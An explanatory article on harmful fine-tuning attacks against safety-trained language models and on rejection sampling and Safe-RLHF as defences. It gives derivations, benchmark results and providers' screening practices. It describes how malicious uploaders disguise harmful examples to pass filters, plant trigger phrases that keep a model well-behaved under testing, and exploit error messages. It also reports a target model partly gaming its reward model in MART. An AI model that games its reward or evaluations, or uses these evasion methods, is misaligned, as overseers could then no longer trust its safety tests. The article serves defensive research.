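# Safe-RLHF and rejection sampling as defences against harmful fine-tuning

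## How fine-tuning undoes safety training and where a defence can act

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in a vast body of text. After this stage, the model may answer harmful requests, such as those for weapon instructions, as readily as harmless ones. Safety training then teaches it to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt a finished model to one task or house style.

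Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained model on data that, deliberately or accidentally, makes it comply with harmful requests. Two proposed defences rely on an automatic judge of harm. Rejection sampling trains only on examples that the judge accepts. Safe-RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness while using a second learned model to limit harm. The effectiveness of both defences depends on how fine-tuning weakens refusals and on who controls the data, the training objective and the weights.

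### Why a few harmful answers weaken refusals in general

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given responses to given prompts. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, each response $T$ tokens long, SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated tokens likelier. The loss has no other term. It treats an explanation of how to shoplift exactly as it treats a correct sum, and it carries no penalty for losing a behaviour that the data never exercise.

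Developers often use this same loss for safety training, with refusals as the responses, so it can either increase or reduce refusals. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns customers that if 60% of the training responses are refusals but only 5% of real requests call for one, the finished model will probably refuse far too often.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers about one topic can weaken refusals on others too. The same weights produce the answer to every prompt, and refusals across many topics seem to rely on the same internal mechanisms. In a handful of varied harmful examples, the model always answers where it used to refuse, so weakening refusal in general fits all of them at once. The policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports the pattern this explanation predicts. After training on ten harmful examples, models grew more willing to help with bomb-making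 and malware, which the examples did not cover. The brief interprets this as the training removing a general guardrail and exposing behaviour that was already present underneath.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on a mix of harmful data and SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They varied $p$, the fraction of fine-tuning examples that are harmful before any filtering. As $p$ rose, so did the model's loss on its original safety data, which suggests forgetting. In a copy without safety training, that loss started high and stayed there, since there was little to forget. The safety-trained model's internal representations of the safety data also drifted further from where they had been before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues call this drift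 a plausible reason for the model's harmful answers, but the fact that both measures rose with $p$ does not prove it. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, so a customer who tests only the intended task will not notice the damage.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training even without harmful examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which purely benign samples also compromised the safety of models already tuned to follow instructions. This limits any defence that screens training examples for harm, because even a perfect judge would let such samples through.

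### The fine-tuning service and its two kinds of user

Much of the research assumes a commercial fine-tuning service. A user uploads prompts with the responses they want, the provider trains its own safety-trained model on them, and the user queries the result over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) writes the starting model, or reference model, as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the fine-tuned model as $\pi_\theta$. The provider wants $\pi_\theta$ to be as safe as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, although it did not choose the data.

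A careless user collects data from real use and does not, or cannot, filter out the harmful exchanges. Huang and colleagues consider this case more common than that of the malicious user, who uploads harmful data on purpose. The malicious user's obvious motive is to obtain a model that complies with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues also describe a less obvious motive, which is to get the provider into legal trouble by eliciting harmful answers from its servers.

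*Shape it Up!* distinguishes careless from malicious users mainly by the share of harmful examples in their fine-tuning data, which is below about 5% for careless users and 100% in the worst case of abuse. A malicious user can also adapt to the defence. They may append reassuring sentences to harmful answers so that a filter passes them, or pair harmful answers with a secret trigger phrase so that the model behaves well in tests and misbehaves when the phrase appears. On services that offer reinforcement learning, they may also write the reward. A careless user does none of this, so a defence that works against accidental harm may not work against a deliberate attack.

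### Judging the data and measuring the damage

A safety classifier, or guardrail model, labels a prompt and response as safe or harmful. Its miss rate $m$ is the share of harmful examples that it labels safe, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless examples that it labels harmful. On one wholly harmful dataset, *Shape it Up!* reported a miss rate of 3% for IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B and 18% for Meta's larger Llama Guard-3-8B. If those rates carried over to an upload of 1,000 examples with a harmful share of $p$ = 5%, the first classifier would miss one or two of the 50 harmful examples and the second about nine. A false-alarm rate of 2% would remove 19 of the 950 harmless examples.

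The rates depend not only on the classifier but also on the data and the harm policy the classifier was trained to apply. *Shape it Up!* notes that differences in policy may explain some of the gap between the two.

A second quantity measures how far training has moved the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the output distribution of the trained model with that of the reference:

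$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that are unlikely under the reference. It matters for safety because it limits how much the probability of a harmful response can change. *Shape it Up!* uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that this probability can differ between the two models by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ on any one prompt. A divergence of 0.02 therefore caps the change at ten percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the cap reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out. Because the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, an average of 0.01 per token reaches 2 after 200 tokens. The guarantee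 also covers only prompts on which the divergence is controlled, so staying close to the reference on arithmetic problems does not limit how much the model's responses to malware requests can change.

Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- PureBad consists entirely of harmful requests with compliant answers, and stands in for a malicious upload.
- BeaverTails is a larger collection of questions and answers with human judgements of harm and preference; experimenters draw harmful training examples from it.
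- GSM8K contains school-level mathematics word problems, and plays the part of the user's legitimate task.
- AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions for testing whether a model still refuses.
- HEx-PHI is another set of harmful test instructions, spread over categories of prohibited use.

The safety score is the percentage of responses to harmful test prompts that a judge finds safe, so higher is safer. Huang and colleagues instead report a harmful score, where lower is better. *Shape it Up!* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. As released, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 90.19 on AdvBench and 75.45 on HEx-PHI. After SFT on PureBad it scored 3.27 and 4.85, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 47.54% to 47.18%. A defence that brings this model back to 75 on HEx-PHI has therefore restored its original level of safety on that benchmark.

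### Before, during and after the user's fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues sort defences by when the provider acts. Before the user arrives, the provider controls everything about the starting model (its safety data, training objective and weights) but knows nothing about the user's data, so it can only try to make the model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Vaccine, for example, trains the model so that later fine-tuning disturbs its internal representations less.

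During fine-tuning, the provider has the user's data and sets the training objective, so it can drop examples, mix in safe ones, add a penalty on KL divergence, or limit how far the weights move. After fine-tuning, it can edit the weights, as Safe LoRA does by projecting the change in the weights onto the direction that separates the safety-trained model from the model before safety training. It can also test the finished model and decline to deploy it. The provider could in principle repeat all of safety training for each customer, but Huang and colleagues think this is too expensive, and it could erase the customisation that the user paid for. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the checks now in use as filtering the dataset, evaluating the tuned model and moderating it while it runs.

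*Shape it Up!* compared methods from all three moments on the same small Llama model. With fine-tuning on PureBad alone, Vaccine scored 10.96 on AdvBench and Safe LoRA 3.88, hardly better than no defence. With a mixture of nine parts GSM8K, one part PureBad and one part trusted safe data, they scored 91.92 and 97.12. Ordinary SFT on that mixture scored 89.50, so most of the improvement came from the safe data and the low harmful share.

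Vaccine also left the model with an MMLU score of 19.38% on the mixture and 9.39% on PureBad, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The experimenters ran every method with its original settings, which may not have suited so small a model, so the figures are weak evidence against acting early in general. Lisa acts during training, alternating between safe data and the user's data while penalising large changes to the weights. It scored 96.54 on AdvBench but solved only 16.68% of the GSM8K problems, against 34.95% for ordinary SFT.

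A provider applies rejection sampling to the user's examples at the middle moment, between upload and training. Safe-RLHF is less tied to one moment, since a provider can use it for the original safety training, in place of SFT when customising a model, or as a repair. Both need a provider in charge of training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, only defences from the first moment still apply.

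### What providers screen in 2026

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. From 6 January 2027, its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Until then, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many responses in any one category fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*.

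The guide describes safety checks on the finished model, but customers' complaints make clear that OpenAI also screens uploaded training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users say that data they call clean was rejected with the message "unsafe training file", and one complains that a dataset was blocked a month after it was prepared. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one under identical settings; a reply announced a fix. Outsiders cannot check whether the files were clean, but the second thread suggests that a provider's verdict can change while the data stay the same.

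According to the software company Tessl, business customers could still use managed fine-tuning in May 2026 for Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and for Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic states in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its technique preserves the model family's low risk of harmful outputs. This claim is about the fine-tuned model's outputs and does not establish whether anyone screens the data customers upload.

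Microsoft has published the plainest description of its safety checks. According to the November 2025 version of its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks each upload for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, at thresholds that customers cannot change. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and withholds it from deployment if too many answers are harmful. Microsoft's May 2026 data-privacy documentation still lists this second check. The company said in early 2026 that it would continue fine-tuning GPT-4o until at least the end of September.

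If Microsoft's check finds harmful content above the set severity in an upload, it stops the entire job. The customer learns which categories failed and must fix the data and try again. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes how this affected a legitimate user. The check rejected her organisation's data for violence, although the flagged examples were essential to the classifier it was building and the organisation already had permission to adjust the content filters on deployed models. The error message also gave line numbers, which help an honest customer fix the data but would also show a malicious one which examples to disguise. Rejection sampling, as researchers define it, instead removes the flagged examples and trains on the rest.

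## Rejection sampling: filtering the user's data or the model's own answers

Researchers use the term "rejection sampling" for two procedures. Data filtering removes flagged examples from a user's upload, while self-sampled rejection trains the model on answers it writes itself instead of the user's answers. Both rely on a safety classifier and end with SFT, but they differ in how much one classifier mistake can change the model.

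The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. In 1951 John von Neumann described a way to sample from a difficult distribution $q$, the target, by drawing from an easier one $g$, the proposal. Given a constant $M$ that the ratio $q(y)/g(y)$ never exceeds, the method accepts each draw $y$ from $g$ with probability $q(y)/(M\,g(y))$, and the accepted draws follow $q$ exactly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which gives this definition, warns that many papers on language models use the term differently. When a safety classifier decides which draws to keep, the acceptance probability is 1 or 0. The proposal is the user's data in data filtering and the model in self-sampled rejection.

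### The two algorithms and their near relations

Data filtering starts from the user's upload, a safety classifier and the provider's safety-trained model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

1. Run the classifier on every uploaded pair of prompt and response.
2. Drop each pair that the classifier labels harmful.
3. Run SFT on the remaining pairs, starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Self-sampled rejection starts from a list of prompts, without responses:

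1. For each prompt, draw $K$ answers from the current model.
2. Run the classifier on each answer together with its prompt.
3. Keep the answers that the classifier labels safe. A prompt with no safe answer contributes nothing.
4. Run SFT on the kept pairs. The developer may then return to step 1 with the updated model.

Data filtering keeps the customer's own responses, so the model can still learn a house style, a file format or new facts. Self-sampled rejection can only reinforce answers the model already gives, so it is poorly suited to customisation but plausible for the original safety training or for repairing a model whose refusals have weakened.

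Best-of-n selection is a closely related method that ranks answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. It draws $n$ answers, scores them with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) and picks the top one, even if all $n$ are harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) uses the name "rejection sampling" for a version without training, in which the system draws 16 answers and shows the two least harmful to a human tester. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) adds a training step, running SFT on the best of $K$ answers to each prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives generating, ranking and then fine-tuning as the standard meaning of rejection sampling.

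Run-time blocking does not change the model's weights. A classifier checks each answer before the user sees it, and if it flags an answer, the service withholds it or samples another. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the provider runs the model.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering the training text and filtering the model's output in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on web text, then prompted it with toxic passages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic was 87%. Removing the most toxic documents before training cut it to 41% at the strictest setting, which kept only 22% of the documents. Filtering the output of the model trained on unfiltered text, with at most four attempts per continuation, cut it to 31%. Using both filters cut it to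 8%. The experiment didn't involve fine-tuning, but it suggests that a provider gains by using both.

### What self-sampled rejection aims at

Let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if the classifier accepts answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 if it does not. The acceptance rate on a prompt is the total probability of the answers that pass:

$$\alpha(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(x,y).$$

Suppose the developer draws answers until one passes. The chance that the first $k$ draws all fail is $(1-\alpha)^k$, and the chance that the next draw is a particular accepted answer $y$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Summing over every possible $k$ gives the distribution of the kept answer:

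$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha(x))^k = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\alpha(x)}.$$

$\pi^{+}$ is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Rejected answers have probability zero, and accepted answers keep their relative probabilities. SFT on the kept answers moves the model towards $\pi^{+}$, because the expected SFT loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is smallest when the two distributions match.

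The bound follows at once. For every answer,

$$\frac{\pi^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha(x)}.$$

If the classifier accepts 60% of the answers to some prompt, filtering makes no answer more than 1.67 times as likely. This limit, $1/\alpha(x)$, is the constant $M$ in von Neumann's terms. If the model would produce a set of detailed weapon instructions once in a million attempts, and the classifier wrongly accepts them, their probability in the target is still under two in a million.

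Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove that $\pi^{+}$ is also the smallest change that satisfies the classifier. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha(x) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi^{+}).$$

The proof takes one line, since $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\,\pi^{+}$ on every accepted answer. Leaving out the rejected answers makes the first term unavoidable. The second term is zero only when $r$ is $\pi^{+}$. Lee and colleagues also show that the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, differs between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^{+}$ by at most $1-\alpha(x)$. If the classifier accepts 98% of the answers to a harmless mathematics question, accuracy on that question changes by at most two percentage points.

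The trained model only approximates the target described above. If the developer keeps a single answer per prompt and trains on it for many passes, the model may memorise that answer and push its probability far above the bound, although a very rare harmful answer would still have to be drawn first. The model can also still produce rejected answers. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, derive the same target for any yes-or-no constraint and point out that fine-tuning never sets a token's probability to exactly zero. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient model that writes token by token can match the target in every case. A provider that needs a guarantee must therefore also reject answers at run time.

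The bound holds for one round. If SFT reached $\pi^{+}$ exactly, a second round with the same prompts and classifier would change nothing, because every answer would pass. Real training doesn't reach $\pi^{+}$ exactly, so later rounds do change the model, and the bounds for each round multiply. For example, acceptance rates of 50% and then 80% allow a rise of at most $2 \times 1.25 = 2.5$ times.

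Repeated rounds can also weaken abilities that the classifier does not check. When Meta trained an early version of Llama 2 only on answers sampled from the previous version, the new model became worse at rhyming in poems. Meta addressed the problem by training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

#### When few answers pass

A low acceptance rate loosens the bound and leaves the procedure with little data. After SFT on PureBad, the small Llama model gave safe answers to about 3% of AdvBench prompts, so a developer who tried to repair it by rejection sampling on its own answers would have to discard roughly 97 of every 100 answers to such prompts.

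Lee and colleagues found a version of this problem in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and can lose some of their safety when developers train them to reason better. In one experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they drew five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 90% is kept 59% of the time, and a prompt with a rate of 50% only 3% of the time, so the training set consisted mostly of prompts that the model already handled safely. Their safety average, which combines the rates of harmful answers on three test sets with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, worsened slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%.

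They got a much better result by changing how they sampled. They placed an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instruction, and the average fell to 4.5%. They used the same classifier family, Llama Guard 3, to select the training answers and to score the three harm tests, so the figure may understate the harm.

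The instruction also means that the procedure's bound no longer holds on harmful prompts, because the answers no longer come from the model's ordinary distribution. That seems a reasonable trade when the instruction makes refusals more likely, but it assumes that the model can still refuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model without earlier safety training may not be able to.

### Why data filtering has no such bound

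In data filtering, the answers come from a distribution that the user chose. Call the user's answers after filtering $u^{+}$. The equation above still applies, with $u^{+}$ in the place of $r$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u^{+}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha(x) + \mathrm{KL}(u^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+}).$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is still the acceptance rate of the model's own answers, not of the upload. The last term measures how much the user's accepted answers differ from the accepted answers the model would have written, and it has no upper bound. Lee and colleagues use this term to explain why answers from another model can disturb the model being trained. A user's upload can do the same, and a malicious user will choose answers that the safety-trained model would almost never give.

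If a model gives the tokens of a 50-token harmful answer a geometric mean probability of 0.1, the whole answer has probability $10^{-50}$, and the model would in practice never generate it during self-sampled rejection. If a user uploads that answer and the classifier misses it, it enters the training set. If its prompt appears only once there, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability 1.

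The SFT loss pushes hardest on the tokens that the model considers least likely. A language model assigns each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a demonstrated token with probability $\pi$, the loss pushes the score up with a force of $1-\pi$. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one with probability 0.001 gets 0.999. In a harmful answer, the least probable tokens are likely to be the first few, where the safety-trained model would have begun a refusal. Once a harmful example gets through the filter, only the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, limit the damage.

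Even a few harmful examples that get past the filter can matter. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five passes, at a cost of less than $0.20, substantially undermined its refusals.

The missing bound also has a benefit. A legal publisher may want answers in a citation format that the model has never produced. Data filtering lets the model learn that format, for the same reason that it lets the model learn from a harmful answer the filter missed. Meta accepted a similar trade-off in Llama 2. It sampled answers only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on them. The smaller models could gain abilities from the larger one, but the training answers weren't limited to what the smaller models would have written themselves.

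### Safety uses before 2025

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a safety-training method that applies rejection sampling to the model's own answers. The researchers started with two copies of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which they had trained to follow instructions but not specifically for safety. One copy, the adversary, wrote prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, and the other, the target, answered them. Two reward models then scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

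A low safety score meant the prompt had succeeded as an attack, so the adversary trained on it to write similar prompts. Answers that cleared both thresholds became SFT data for the target. Each new round used the updated versions of both models, so the attacks improved along with the defence.

The helpfulness threshold kept the target from learning to refuse everything. One prompt was a request for a tweet based on a stereotype about drug users in San Francisco. The target called the stereotype untrue and declined. Its answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the procedure dropped it. Another prompt was a question about what people who wanted to skip taxes would say to their accountant. The target replied that evasion was illegal and suggested questions about lawful savings. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness and went into the training data.

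The reward model that picked the training answers also rated the target's answers to a set of hostile test prompts. It rated 31.4% of them unsafe before the first round, and 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8% after each of the four rounds. Human annotators put the rate at 17.2% before training and 8.0% after it, a fall of about half, compared with 85% by the reward model's ratings. The reward model rated more answers unsafe than the annotators did before training and fewer after it, which suggests that the target had partly learned to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds.

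This method also had a low acceptance rate. In the first round, too few answers passed both thresholds, so Ge and colleagues added answers that the target model had written under a safety instruction, much as Lee and colleagues later did. In the last round, they drew several answers to each prompt. They stopped when only about one in ten of the adversary's prompts still worked, because new training data had become hard to find.

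MART shows that rejection sampling from a model's own answers can build up refusals, but Ge and colleagues did not test whether those refusals persist after fine-tuning on a hostile upload. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, filtered contaminated fine-tuning data without a separate guardrail model. Their filter takes the model's internal representation of each example, subtracts the average over the upload, and finds the directions along which the examples vary most. Harmful examples tend to lie far out along these directions, so the filter drops any example beyond a threshold, which Choi and colleagues tuned on 100 labelled examples. The method relies on harm being a main source of variation in the upload. If the whole upload were harmful, the filter would have no harmless examples to separate from the rest.

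One study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 BeaverTails examples, a quarter of them harmful. With no filter, 39.9% of the model's answers to the test questions were harmful. The study's filter reduced this to 28.8%. Removing the same number of examples at random gave 37.9%, so the choice of examples mattered. Removing the examples that a language model classified as harmful gave 40.6%, no better than using no filter.

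Choi and colleagues also tested a perfect filter, using the dataset's own labels to remove every harmful example from an upload that was 30% harmful. The model still answered harmfully 32.0% of the time, compared with 40.9% without filtering. It may have answered some of those prompts harmfully before fine-tuning, but the result fits the evidence that benign data can weaken safety too. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also notes that filtering leaves this gap. The effect of benign data seems to vary, though. *Vaccine* (2024), which introduced the defence of that name, observes that benign fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce safety and that the outcome depends on the model and the dataset.

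### The worst-case test in *Shape it Up!*

*Shape it Up!* showed that several of the more elaborate defences proposed by 2025 did worse than data filtering. In the worst case that the paper considers, a malicious user uploads only harmful examples and the provider has no trusted safe data to mix in. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad under each defence, then measured safety on AdvBench and HEx-PHI and capability on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The filter used Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, which missed 3% of the PureBad examples.

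| Model | AdvBench safety | HEx-PHI safety | MMLU accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 90.19 | 75.45 | 47.54 | 59.14 |
| Plain SFT | 3.27 | 4.85 | 47.18 | 58.71 |
| Vaccine | 10.96 | 10.61 | 9.39 | 0.09 |
| Safe LoRA | 3.88 | 5.45 | 47.17 | 58.71 |
| Deep Token | 51.54 | 35.76 | 46.52 | 55.97 |
| Data filtering | 79.23 | 56.36 | 47.26 | 58.88 |

Vaccine left the model hardly safer and close to useless. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0.09%, far below guessing, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers. *Shape it Up!* attributes Safe LoRA's failure to the weights having changed so little during training on harmful data that its projection had little to correct.

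Deep Token did best of the three. It adds a strong penalty that keeps the first five tokens of each response close to the original model's, on the theory that a refusal depends mostly on how the response begins. The penalty would counter the strong push on the opening tokens, but the model still trained on every harmful example in the upload.

Data filtering kept most of the model's safety and nearly all of its measured capability, but its lead on this test is partly an effect of the set-up. PureBad contains no legitimate task, so the provider could have kept the AdvBench score at 90.19 by declining to train. For the same reason, the capability scores show only that filtering did not harm general knowledge, not that a customer would have got a useful model. Filtering also left very little to train on, since a classifier with a 3% miss rate would pass about three of 100 uploaded examples,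 while the other defences were applied to the full set.

The classifier caught 97% of the harmful data, but the few examples it missed still lowered the AdvBench score by 11 points and the HEx-PHI score by 19, compared with the released model. This would be expected, since filtering does not limit how far a missed example can move the model, especially when the experimenters trained for ten passes over the data. With a weaker classifier, the AdvBench score was only 56.35.

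All the methods ran with their original settings, which may have put Deep Token at a particular disadvantage because its penalty depends on weights chosen by hand for other models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models it was designed for, Deep Token scored 95.38 on AdvBench after the same kind of attack, against 99.81 for the untouched model. The comparison therefore supports the modest claim that a more complicated defence should have to beat a simple filter with a good classifier. The paper's own method, which judges parts of a response separately, did beat the filter in this test, scoring 89.42 on AdvBench.

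*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) proposes using a safety-trained teacher model to filter the user's examples during fine-tuning. According to the survey of defences in *Antibody* (2026), the teacher also passes its safety knowledge to the model being fine-tuned.

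## Safe-RLHF: helpfulness maximised under a limit on harm

Safe-RLHF gives each answer a graded harm score and uses it during training to make harmful answers less likely, whereas rejection sampling accepts or rejects each answer outright. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* for a model's initial safety training. They did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful data, so the method's value as a defence needs separate evidence.

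### Two rankings instead of one

Ordinary RLHF begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the one they prefer. If one answer is more helpful but also more harmful, annotators have to weigh these qualities against each other to give a single ranking, and different annotators may weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking how to become a serial killer. One answer is less harmful because it refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more helpful because it is complete and well organised.

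Safe-RLHF collects judgements of helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators first check each prompt and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single combined ranking. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the gain is modest.

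The same research group published its preference data in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which contains 333,963 safety annotations covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. The annotators judged each question and answer together, so a responsible reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. They agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time.

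Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, followed with a dataset of 265,000 labelled pairs and 166,800 comparisons. They expanded the list of harms to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. A person recovers from a minor harm without outside help, while a severe harm affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response. GPT-4 proposed labels, which human annotators revised.

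### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, which gives each answer a single number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator found more helpful and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two rewards into the predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

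This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would not change it, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. That is acceptable for helpfulness, which the developer just wants to maximise, but a limit on harm needs a fixed point on the scale.

The cost model $C$ supplies one. It learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together:

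$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the *more harmful* of the two answers, and the label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term is the same pairwise loss as before. The other two terms are for classification and push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

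Suppose the model gives a harmful answer a cost of 1.5 and a refusal a cost of −2. The pairwise term contributes 0.03 to the loss and the classification terms contribute 0.33. If both costs increase by 3, to 4.5 and 1, the gap between them and the pairwise term don't change, but the classification terms rise to 1.32 because the refusal now has a positive cost.

Dai and colleagues interpret the classification terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that is exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The predicted chance that a person would find an answer with cost $C$ more harmful than the imaginary one is $\sigma(C)$, or 88% at a cost of 2. Nobody has to write the imaginary answer, because the safety label already records which of the two would be judged more harmful.

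On test data from the first round of training, the cost model put 95.62% of answers on the correct side of zero and picked the more harmful of two answers 74.47% of the time. The share on the correct side was only about 85% in the two later rounds. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues compared a cost model's scores with human annotators' grades and found that a score of zero fell between the lowest grade that counted as safe and the highest that counted as unsafe.

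The rankings seem to add information that safety labels lack. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 harm classifiers and used their highest probability as the cost. GPT-4 judged the resulting model less harmful than the starting model in 64.50% of comparisons, compared with 82.57% when the cost model was used. One plausible reason is that a ranking also records which of two harmful answers is worse, so training can reward a partial improvement.

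### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues would like every answer that the model could give to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot enforce this, because training covers only a sample of the possible answers. They therefore limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le\tau .$$

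The averages are taken over the training prompts and the current model's answers to them, so the training is on-policy. The limit $\tau$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, so in the later rounds the average answer had to be well inside the safe region. The average can still meet the limit when a few answers are harmful, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint.

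The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, folds the limit into a single expression:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-\tau\big)\Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of harm. If the average cost is above the limit, increasing $\lambda$ makes the expression worse without bound, so no solution can exceed the limit. If the average cost is below the limit, the best $\lambda$ is zero and only helpfulness counts.

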